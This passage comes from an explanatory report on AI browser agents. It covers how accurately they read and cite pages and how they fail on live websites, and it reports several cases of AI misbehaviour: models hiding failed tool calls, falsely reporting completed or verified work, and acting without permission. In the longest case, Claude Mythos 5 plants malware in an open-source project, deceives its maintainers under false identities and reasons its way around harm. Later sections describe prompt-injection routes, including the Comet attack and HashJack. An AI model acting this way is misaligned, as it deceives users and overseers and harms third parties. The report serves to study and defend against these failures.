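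In this design, Amazon receives requests from the user's browser, in the user's logged-in session, much as it would if the user were shopping without help. Perplexity's servers do not communicate with Amazon's, which became central when Amazon sued over Comet. They do, however, receive pictures of the pages Amazon sends to the user, and these may include the user's name, address and past orders. Comet therefore differs less from a cloud browser in privacy than it first appears.

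### The end of ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI once had a complete browser of its own, ChatGPT Atlas, which launched on the Mac on 21 October 2025. It used Chromium, the same foundation as Chrome (Notebookcheck, 2026). New users could import bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history from their old browser. Agent mode was at first a preview for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*.

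In March 2026 OpenAI announced plans to combine Atlas, Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app into one program. On 7 May, while Atlas was still available, OpenAI released a Codex extension for Chrome. Neowin's *OpenAI Codex can now work directly in Chrome on macOS and Windows* (2026) reported that the extension could work in several tabs in the background while the user continued browsing.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue its Atlas browser, which stopped working on 9 August, less than ten months after its release. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed users to the desktop app for longer tasks and to the Chrome extension for help while browsing. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI sets Aug. 9 end date for ChatGPT Atlas* reported that the app would also include ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks.

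Bookmarks, history and open tabs did not transfer automatically, so users had to save them before the closing date. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, deleting ChatGPT conversations does not delete Atlas's "browser memories" or cookies, and uninstalling Atlas may not delete them either.

The extension gradually took over what Atlas had done. By the end of July, users could highlight text on a page and ask about it, or compare information from several open tabs, as TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs* (2026) describes. An update in October let ChatGPT Work control Chrome tabs to fill in forms, send messages and download files. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* (2026) reported that the extension had about 7 million users and also worked in Edge, Brave and Opera. Claude in Chrome supports only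 Chrome.

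## How accurately assistants report what a page says

An assistant can make a mistake at any point between requesting a page and citing it. The resulting wrong answers can look alike to the user, but they have different causes and need different checks.

### Five ways to get a page wrong

Sometimes the assistant never retrieved the page. The kettle shop may have blocked the request or required a login, or the model may have answered without using its web tool. The model can still give a plausible answer from its training data or from the few lines a search engine shows under a link. To check, the user can ask for an exact sentence from the page and look for it with the browser's find function. If it isn't there, the model invented it or took it from somewhere else. Some apps also list the pages the assistant used, and the shop's page should be among them.

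The assistant may have received only part of the page, because the tool did not run the page's scripts or because it cut the text off at a token limit. A typical sign is that the assistant confidently says the page does not mention something. The user can check by searching the page for more than one word for the subject, such as both "guarantee" and "warranty".

When an assistant reads an old copy of a page, it gives an answer that used to be correct. Prices, stock levels and the names of office holders are especially likely to be out of date. Opening the live page usually reveals the error, and if the tool records when it retrieved the copy, the assistant can tell the user that date.

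A model can also misread complete, current text. It might drop the words "up to" from "up to two years", or present a customer's complaint as the shop's statement. To catch such errors, the user has to compare the answer with the passage and the sentences around it, because a short quotation may omit an exception.

A citation may lead to a page that does not support the claim. The model may have taken the claim from another page or from its training data and attached the wrong link, so the claim could still be true. If the link is broken, the page may have moved or may never have existed. A web archive can sometimes show whether it existed.

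Nearly all of these checks involve opening the page, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

### A page cut off before the answer

Suppose limescale has ruined a year-old kettle, and the owner asks an assistant whether the shop will repair it for free. The shop's terms page is 12,000 tokens long, but the assistant's developer has limited it to 5,000 tokens per page.

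| Tokens | Content | Reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,900 | Menus and cookie notice | Yes |
| 1,901–4,600 | Delivery and returns | Yes |
| 4,601–5,000 | "We guarantee all our kettles for two years." | Yes |
| 5,001–9,300 | How to make a claim, postage, repairs abroad | No |
| 9,301–9,500 | "The guarantee does not cover limescale damage." | No |
| 9,501–12,000 | Privacy and company details | No |

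The model has received a sentence that seems to answer the question, so it replies that the shop will repair the kettle for free because it is less than two years old, and cites the terms page. An owner who follows the link will find the two-year guarantee as reported, so a quick check seems to confirm the wrong answer. Searching the page for "limescale" would reveal the exclusion.

The model can avoid this mistake more easily if the fetching tool adds a note that it has cut the page. The model can then request the rest or warn the owner that it has read only part of the terms. Without a note, the model must infer the cut from other signs, such as a sentence that breaks off. Here the text stops at the end of a sentence, so the page seems complete.

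An owner who suspects that a page's text was cut off can ask the assistant for the last sentence it received and find that sentence on the page. If a lot of text follows it, the assistant probably didn't read the rest.

### News answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about news and current affairs. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked on the study with the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages, and professional journalists reviewed the answers.

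*AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* (AIB) reports at least one significant issue in 45% of assistants' answers about news. Sources were missing, misleading or incorrect in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information; some answers had both. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing, according to the EBU (2025).

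An answer with a sourcing problem can still be true. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists sourcing errors that include invented links, claims about sources that a reader cannot verify, and stories credited to the wrong publisher. The journalists judged only the finished answers, so the figures do not show how many errors came from a missing page, an old copy or a misreading.

The EBU and BBC found some improvement since an earlier BBC study in 2025, but they could not directly compare the results from all the broadcasters with the earlier ones. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures. The companies have replaced their models since then, so 45% is not an estimate of today's error rate. More people are probably exposed to such errors now, because the Reuters Institute's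 annual survey found that use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026.

More recently, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact spent ten weeks testing five leading models on facts about public life that change over time. It found persistent failures, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. The charity called its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* because answers could change from one day to the next. Someone who tests a model on a single day, or asks it only once, can therefore miss an error.

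An answer can also be unsound even when its facts are accurate. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got the facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that subtly supported conspiracy theories. Checking each sentence against its source would not reveal this kind of error.

### Whether citations support the claims

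Researchers have measured citations most closely in "deep research" agents, which search many pages and write a long report. One 2025 benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, has 100 PhD-level research tasks and checks whether each cited page supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the share of citations that did so ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

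The same paper reports lower scores on DRACO, a 2026 benchmark with 100 tasks from ten fields, taken from real use of Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, the two weakest areas in the test. These results suggest that a high score on one set of questions may not carry over to another. They do not mean that citations got worse between 2025 and 2026, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring.

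Neither kind of score shows how often an assistant invents a web address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* separates citations to pages that do not exist from citations to real pages that do not support the claim, and notes that existing benchmarks did not check whether cited pages exist. A user can detect a dead link with one click, but an unsupported claim takes longer because the page opens normally and is often about the right subject.

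An assistant may have found evidence for a claim even if it cites the wrong page or no page at all. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared the claims in chat assistants' answers with the pages the assistants cited and the other pages their searches returned. Cited pages supported most of the claims for which the researchers found evidence, but a substantial share had support only in search results that the assistant didn't cite. The researchers found no support in either group of pages for other claims, which may have come from the model's training data.

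The study also scored the claims for factual accuracy. In ChatGPT's answers, claims supported by the attached citation averaged 3.47, those supported by another cited page averaged 3.35, and those supported only by uncited search results averaged 3.33. Claims without any support scored lower. The first three scores are close, which suggests that accuracy depends more on whether the assistant found evidence than on whether it attached the right link. But a wrong link makes it hard for the user to tell a true claim from an invented one.

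Even a citation that supports the claim may point to an unreliable page. If the kettle shop falsely advertises that its kettle boils in 20 seconds, an assistant can repeat this and cite the page correctly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey published in August, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to the source's reliability. One benchmark it describes, ReportBench, compares cited statements with their sources and checks uncited statements against the web.

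OpenAI tests general factual accuracy by rerunning ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. It checks whether a new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, states that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. The difference was largest when the models had little time to reason. These conversations are unusually difficult and do not all involve web pages, so the test does not show how often ChatGPT misreports a page in ordinary use.

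### When the search tool is broken

An assistant whose search fails should tell the user. If it instead answers from its training data as if it had looked the answer up, the user has no warning that the price of a kettle, for example, may be years old.

OpenAI tests for this directly by giving a model a task that would normally require a search, making the search tool unavailable, and counting how often the model doesn't mention the problem in its final message. A related test uses coding tasks and counts misleading statements, including false claims that the model completed an action, ran a check or is still working. The table shows the older model's failure rate as a multiple of the newer model's, with both at the highest reasoning setting.

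| Newer model | Older model | Broken search | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 times | 4 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | nearly 16 times | nearly 8 times |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | nearly 3 times | more than 3 times |

OpenAI used slightly updated tests for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, so the first row is not directly comparable with the other two. The ratios also do not show how often a model fails, since a tenfold improvement could mean a fall in the failure rate from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%.

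OpenAI ran these tests without the standard instructions it adds in its own products to prevent such deception. It also chose the coding tasks because they tend to provoke false reports. Both choices probably make failures more common than in ordinary use.

A model can conceal a tool failure even when its reasoning mentions it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reviews cases that a monitor missed because it could read only the model's reasoning. In that reasoning, the model noted that the tools were unavailable, but often treated the fault as temporary or planned to disclose it. Its final answer could still present unverified work as complete. A monitor therefore has to compare the answer with what the tools returned.

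OpenAI's deception tests date back to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company later added a test for "calculator hacking", a behavior it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking and describes as using the calculator tool to avoid citations. It found no cases of this when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol's use in ChatGPT.

Models from more than one company have this problem. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 popular models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and mismatched sources of information. The researchers looked for agents that concealed a failure and did something the user had not requested without reporting it. For example, an agent that cannot open the kettle shop's page might take the price from another shop and present it as the answer.

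Anthropic tracks similar failures in Claude, including invented inputs and important omissions. Claude Mythos Preview scored better than any other Claude model tested up to then on nearly every measure of honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card.

### False reports of completed actions

A browser agent also has to report the results of its own actions accurately. Suppose it fills in a shop's form for returning a kettle and clicks "Submit". The shop rejects the form because the agent has not chosen a reason for the return, but the error message appears above the visible part of the page. The harness confirms only the click, so an agent that does not check the page may tell the user that the return is booked. The user may not discover the mistake until the deadline has passed.

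In other cases, the conversation contains the error message and the agent still reports success. The user can detect either kind of false report by looking for confirmation from the shop, such as an email, a reference number or an entry in the account's order history. Asking the agent whether it is sure is a weaker check, because it may repeat its first answer without looking at the page again.

OpenAI's published measurements of false reports come mostly from chat and coding, so they give only a rough idea of how web agents behave. To compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had each model write a new final reply, and labelled the replies automatically. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty 10% less often. OpenAI compared many kinds of behaviour without correcting for the number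 of comparisons, so one or both differences could be due to chance.

OpenAI also found a serious example in its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although its reasoning showed that it had not. When a user challenged it, the model found that the script had inserted the expected answer. OpenAI observed other fabricated research results too, and suspected that the model's greater persistence partly caused its misbehaviour in coding work.

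In a later simulation of about 50,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, an automated monitor flagged less serious forms of misbehaviour in 14.80% of tasks for GPT-6 Sol, compared with 19.67% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Concealed uncertainty and deception were among the categories that fell most. Both rates include other kinds of misbehaviour, such as ignoring instructions, so the share of tasks with a false report is smaller.

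In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed further cases of models fabricating information during testing. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company said the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's safety standards, as Moon reported in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026). In internal tests, the model had acted without users' permission and had not accurately disclosed what it had done, according to Cross in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had failed some of the company's requirements, including transparent reporting of its actions.

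OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, reports that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a news report that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests, but does not say which model it was compared with. The progress OpenAI measured between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 thus partly reversed within about two months.

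## What goes wrong on live websites without an attacker

Even without an attacker, an agent that reports its work accurately can still fail at a task or do something the user never wanted. Live websites change while the agent is using them, and its actions there have real consequences.

### Why a live site is harder than a test copy

Researchers often test agents on copies of websites that they run on their own servers. A copy of the kettle shop would have the same products, prices and layout at the start of every run. If the agent ordered ten kettles by mistake, the researchers would reset the server and nobody would have to pay.

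A real online shop may move the basket link overnight or test a new checkout on half its visitors. A discount offer may pop up a few seconds after the page loads and cover the button the agent needs. If the login expires halfway through an order, the shop sends the agent to a sign-in page, which may ask for a password or one-time code that only the user has.

Some mistakes on a live site cannot be undone. The user can take an extra kettle out of the basket and can perhaps cancel an order, but cannot recall an email that has reached someone's inbox. Retrying is also risky. If the shop took the payment but its confirmation page failed to load, clicking "Pay" again may buy a second kettle.

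### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes *n* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*. If errors are independent and the agent never corrects one, its chance of completing the task is *p<sup>n</sup>*. For 30 steps at 98% each:

```
0.98^30 ≈ 0.55
```

An agent that gets 98% of its steps right would therefore fail almost half of its 30-step tasks. At 99% per step it would complete 74% of them, and it would need about 99.65% per step to complete 90%.

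Real agents' results differ from this calculation, partly because agents correct some of their errors. An agent that opens the wrong kettle's page can go back. An agent that got 98% of steps right and repaired half of its errors would do about as well as one that got 99% right and repaired none.

Errors also cluster by site. An agent that cannot operate one shop's date picker will fail there every time but may do well elsewhere. If an agent got every step right on half of all sites and 96% of steps right on the other half, its average accuracy would be 98% per step. It would complete about 65% of 30-step tasks, compared with 55% if its accuracy were 98% on every site.

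After a wrong turn, the agent may not recognize that it is on the wrong page, and every later step builds on the mistake. Steps also differ in importance. An unnecessary scroll wastes a few seconds, but a mistaken click on "Pay" costs money. The success rate per step is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will perform, so researchers have to test agents on whole tasks.

### Success rates on whole tasks

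BreakingWeb, the benchmark by Yin and colleagues, tests agents on whole tasks and scores them from the website's own records, regardless of whether the agent claims success. A run passes only if the records show every change the task required and no change to anything the agent should have left alone. In one Gmail task, the agent has to mark five unread invoice emails as read. It fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five and an unrelated message.

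The researchers can score this way because they run the seven websites themselves. A tester on a live site usually can't access the server's records and has to judge from what the page displays, which may be wrong.

Each agent attempted 519 tasks twice, once on the original site and once after the researchers had changed it to make the task harder. The agents received pages as text and could take at most 40 actions per run. The time limit was between 10 and 20 minutes, depending on the model. The last column covers only runs on the changed sites.

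| | Passed, unmodified site | Passed, changed site | Failed among runs the agent declared finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |
| People, first attempt | 76.4% | 66.4% | not reported |
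| People, second attempt | 80.7% | 75.0% | not reported |

The best agent came close to a person's first attempt on the unmodified sites but was about 22 percentage points behind on the modified ones. The comparison is not exact because the people attempted only 140 of the tasks.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which would probably score higher. The rates also don't apply directly to live websites. A live site has problems only some of the time, which suggests a rate between the two columns for similar tasks. But it may also block automated visitors or fail in ways the researchers did not reproduce.

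### Making the same task harder

Yin and colleagues kept the user's instruction and the conditions for passing the same in both runs, so the difference in score comes from the change to the site and some random variation between runs. They made changes in four places:

| Where | Examples |
|---|---|
| Content, before the page loads | Similar-looking decoy records, phishing emails, planted wrong answers |
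| Data on the server | Scrambled dates, hidden labels |
| Traffic between browser and server | Slow replies, temporary errors, expired logins, false reports of success |
| The page in the browser | Pop-ups, labels beside the wrong field, clicks that do nothing |

Every change had to resemble a real kind of failure and leave a sign that the agent could detect. A competent user also had to be able to work around it with a few extra actions. Most changes are ordinary faults, but a few, such as the phishing emails, imitate attacks.

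On average, the changes lowered the six agents' pass rates by 22.9 points. On the changed site, each agent failed between 40% and 68% of the tasks it had solved on the unmodified site. Chance explains only a little of this. If results varied a lot from run to run, the agents would also have passed many tasks on the changed site that they had failed on the unmodified one, but judging from the figures, this happened in only 2% or 3% of tasks for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

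The agents coped fairly well with slow or unreliable responses, which mostly required them to wait or try again. They did much worse when they had to abandon a failing approach or check whether an action had taken effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell by 37.8 points in the first case and 39.4 in the second.

False reports of success caused the most failures. In these runs, the website responded as if it had saved a change, but the server's data stayed the same. The agents failed 70% of these runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed a task to return an item on the unmodified Amazon site. On the modified site, it submitted the form, received a success response and declared the task finished at step five. It could have checked the order's status and found that the return was missing.

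False success responses made up 16% of runs on changed sites, and they are probably much rarer on real sites. Yin and colleagues report that the results stayed stable when they weighted the kinds of change differently. The exact size of the drop still depends on which faults they included, and it would be far smaller for an agent that met mostly slow pages.

Of the text agents' classified failures, 75% ended with the agent declaring the run finished while a required change was missing. Only 7% came from problems such as repeating the same action without progress. The agent that returned the item took five steps without a wrong click and failed because it left out a sixth. Failures like this look very different from the steady accumulation of small errors in the 98% calculation. Allowing such agents more steps would probably help little, since they stop by themselves. Yin and colleagues suggest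 having them reread the relevant page before they finish.

Agents that received only screenshots failed differently. In 57% of their classified failures, they never declared the run finished, and in most of these runs the agent was stuck repeating one action at least five times in a row. A final check would not help these agents much until they get better at finding the controls.

People handled the changes mainly by spending more time and effort. On their first attempts, the median time rose 8%, from about 76 to 82 seconds, and the median number of clicks, keystrokes and other browser events rose 27%.

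### The gap between looking and acting

Even an agent that reads a page correctly may act on it too late, because the page can change while the model is choosing an action. Suppose an agent that works from screenshots wants the steel kettle, and a banner loads slowly above the search results:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The harness takes a screenshot. The steel kettle's "Add to basket" button is at (450, 300). |
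| 2 s | The banner appears and pushes the results down. The glass kettle's button is now at (450, 300). |
| 9 s | The model replies with a click at (450, 300). |
| 9.1 s | The harness clicks there, and the shop adds the glass kettle to the basket. |

The model output the right click point for the page it received, and the harness clicked exactly there. A person would probably have noticed the banner and moved the mouse.

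Jiang and colleagues found a real example on the Forbes home page, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area a reader would click, so the agent's click opens the advertiser's page. They call the flaw a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability, a term from operating systems. For example, a program checks that it may open a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it.

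Their definition uses two page states: *s<sub>c</sub>*, when the harness captures the page, and *s<sub>u</sub>*, when it carries out the action *a*. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that the action refers to in state *s*. The flaw occurs when

```
s_c ≠ s_u   and   Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)
```

Under this definition, a change to an advertisement elsewhere on the page does no harm, because the action still refers to the same thing. But in the kettle example, the click refers to a different button.

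Jiang and colleagues built nine pages that change at set times, then tested ten open-source agents on them and on five real websites that change by themselves. Seven of the agents click at screen coordinates, and three act on page elements.

| What changes | Example | Coordinate agents that failed | Element agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout (5 cases) | A subscription pop-up covers a link | All 7, in every case | None |
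| Values (7 cases) | A ticket's price rises from $500 to $700 | All 7, in every case | All 3, in every case |
| Time limits (2 cases) | A one-time password expires | All 7, in both cases | All 3, in both cases |

The agents that selected elements by id avoided the layout failures because an id still leads to the right button after the layout shifts. One agent, Midscene, received the page's structure but clicked at coordinates, and it failed every layout case.

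An element id does not protect against a changed price. The user had asked for a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, but the "Buy" button did not change when the price rose, so all ten agents bought the ticket at $700. On many real sites, a later checkout page would give the agent another chance to notice the new price, but a one-click purchase would not.

An agent can get stuck in a loop when a site uses codes that expire. If the agent is too slow to enter a code before it expires, the site rejects the code and issues another, which expires too. After enough failed attempts, the site may lock the account.

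The researchers chose pages that were likely to cause trouble, so the results show that many agents have the flaw, but not how often it affects ordinary online shopping.

### Exploiting the gap, and a possible fix

A dishonest website can also create the gap deliberately. In one of the test cases, the page shows a "Continue Reading" button. A few seconds later, a script places a subscription prompt over it, with "Subscribe Now" at the same point on the screen. The agent's click then starts a subscription. The page contains no hidden instructions and looks normal to a human visitor, who has seen many such prompts. The site's owner doesn't need to time the prompt precisely, because it only has to appear while the model is working.

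Jiang and colleagues propose checking for changes to the page immediately before each action. While the model is choosing the action, two monitoring functions built into the browser record changes. One records when a script adds, removes or edits elements, text and important attributes, and the other records changes in the size of visible elements. If neither has recorded anything by the time the model replies, the harness carries out the action. Otherwise it cancels the action and alerts the user.

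After the check was added to an OpenAI sample agent that had failed all 14 cases, the agent took no wrong actions in ten runs of each case. A warning in the model's instructions to be careful about page changes made no measurable difference. It cannot help much, because the model still has only the earlier version of the page.

The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and cut the time between the last look at the page and the click from around ten seconds to about 0.13 seconds. It would be hard for a website to time a change to fall within so short a gap, especially as the model's reply time varies.

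A cancelled action counted as a success in this test, even though the user's task was unfinished. Many sites refresh their advertisements constantly, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that these harmless changes can cause unnecessary pauses. On a busy news site, the check might interrupt the agent at nearly every step. The check also doesn't speed up a model that is too slow to enter a one-time code before it expires.

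A more precise method would need browser support. The agent could send a click with a condition, for example that the same button is still in the same place with the same label. The browser would check the condition and click in a single operation. If the condition failed, the browser would return an error so that the agent could look again. Another proposal is to let an agent briefly freeze the area around a button while it clicks.

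A harness could also have a language model check after each action whether the page shows the intended result. This would catch some wrong clicks in time to undo them, but it requires another model call at every step and would come too late to prevent a mistaken payment or message.

### Unwanted changes by the agent itself

Agents also do harm by choosing the wrong action on a page that has not moved. In 18% of the text agents' classified failures in BreakingWeb, the agent made every required change but broke another condition of the task, usually by altering data it should have left alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this happened in 26% of its classified failures, or about 75 of its 519 runs on the changed sites.

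The true number of unwanted alterations may be higher, because Yin and colleagues put runs that also missed a required change in a different category. Agents that complete more of the required work are therefore more likely to have their unwanted alterations counted here, so the high share for Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't necessarily mean that it was more prone to them than the others.

These tests damaged only data that the researchers could restore. On a live site, a model making a similar mistake might archive an email from the user's bank along with the invoices, or return a kettle the user wanted to keep.

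### Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source project

In a more serious case, which involved real people, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project between 25 and 28 July 2026. This happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test as a cybersecurity challenge in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network.

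The agent searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found a project that it seems to have wrongly connected with the challenge. It submitted a harmful change to the project, then created false identities to press for the change to be accepted. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, the agent emailed both maintainers under invented names and hid instructions in a public bug report to mislead other people's coding agents.

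When another user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then posted a supporting comment from a second account, and a summary of its reasoning shows that it timed the comment to look independent. An outsider who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

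The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous uses. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to keep their attacks off the open internet. In some runs, an error in the task prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended limits.

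AISI's incident report does not specify whether the agents used a browser. They worked in isolated virtual machines with internet access to download tools. The incident is therefore evidence about what a model may do when it can reach live websites, not about how well it controls a browser.

Unsanctioned actions occurred in a minority of runs. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and identified 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions.

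Willison considers the attacks entirely unsurprising, given the open internet connection and the missing filters. These conditions explain how the agent could act, but not fully why it deceived people. AISI (2026) points out that in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. It adds that the question matters beyond testing because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised.

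### Did the model know its target was real?

During the test, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this belief explained the attack. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on during its long task, adding that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The agent then continued from the edited summary, with a simulator in place of the internet.

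After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking, and it did so in every run even with 16 additions. After the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked much less often, but still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such a file. Every argument the researchers judged clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the agent to carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training to complete tasks contributes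 to it, but they didn't have the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to test whether other models would do the same. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
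| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, the model's reasoning correctly identified the tool results as fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet. The figures for the newer Claude models may be low because these models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, and behaved well for that reason. All of these results come from cybersecurity challenges, and a model doing an ordinary shopping task has much less reason to attack anyone.

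The models also differed in the reasons they gave for stopping short of an attack. For most of the newer ones, the main reason was that it would be harmful or outside the task. For Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the main reason was practical obstacles. In one run, Mythos 5 could not get an email account, and a CAPTCHA prevented it from opening a GitHub account. An agent in the user's own browser may face neither obstacle if the user is already signed in to email and GitHub.

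## How instructions planted in web pages redirect an agent

Claude Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project without anyone telling it to. An outsider can also deliberately steer an agent through prompt injection, even if neither the browser nor the website has a bug.

### Why a model can mistake a page for its user

When a user asks for a summary of the steel kettle's reviews, the harness combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page into one input. In simplified form, it might look like this:

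```
Help the user with the page below.
User's request: Summarize the reviews of the steel kettle.
Page: "Boils fast and pours well."
      "The lid is stiff."
      [a sentence telling AI assistants to do something else]
```

A person can easily see which line comes from the user, but the model receives everything, including the labels, as a single sequence of tokens. Rijo points out in *Explaining prompt injection* (2026) that nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from text the model should only read.

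An agent's developer can put labels around the page's text and train the model to ignore instructions between them. This makes the model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but the model still has to judge from wording and context which text to follow, and clever wording can mislead it.

Even rare failures matter, because an attacker can try many times. Suppose a model resists 99% of planted instructions and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is then

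```
1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95
```

Real attempts are not independent, because a planted sentence that fails once will often fail again. But the attacker can change the sentence after each failure.

### Where planted text can sit

An attacker doesn't need to own a website, because many pages display text from strangers.

| Place | Who can put text there | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Visible page text | The site's owner | The text, if the user reads that far |
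| Hidden page text | The site's owner, or someone who has broken into the site | Nothing |
| Comments, reviews and posts | Anyone with an account | One entry among many |
| Emails and calendar invitations | Anyone who knows the user's address | A message the user may not have opened |
| Adverts | Anyone who buys the space | An advert |
| Images | Whoever supplies the picture | A picture, perhaps with very faint text |
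| The end of a web address | Whoever writes the link | A link to a genuine site |

Researchers have demonstrated attacks from several of these places. In 2025, the browser company Brave put instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until clicked. When a user asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarize the page, it followed the instructions, went to the user's email and sent messages from it to an outside server, according to SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack*. Brave also reported flaws in Fellou, another AI browser, and warned that attackers could reach users' bank, email and work accounts, according to Search Engine Journal's *Brave Reveals Systemic Security Issues In AI Browsers*.

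Email is an especially convenient route because the attacker can choose the victim. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, Zenity Labs made five products act against their users: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, and that the victim did not have to click anything.

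An attacker may also be able to steer an agent with images instead of words. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes WebInject, an earlier attack that makes small changes to a page's pixels so that a screenshot of the page steers the model towards a chosen action. The attacker must know the agent's inner workings to calculate the changes, so the method is hard to use against a commercial product.

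HashJack, a technique that SlashGear also covers, places the instructions after the # sign in a web address. The browser does not send that part of the address to the website, so the link can lead to a legitimate site whose owner has no planted text to find or remove.

### What an attacker can gain

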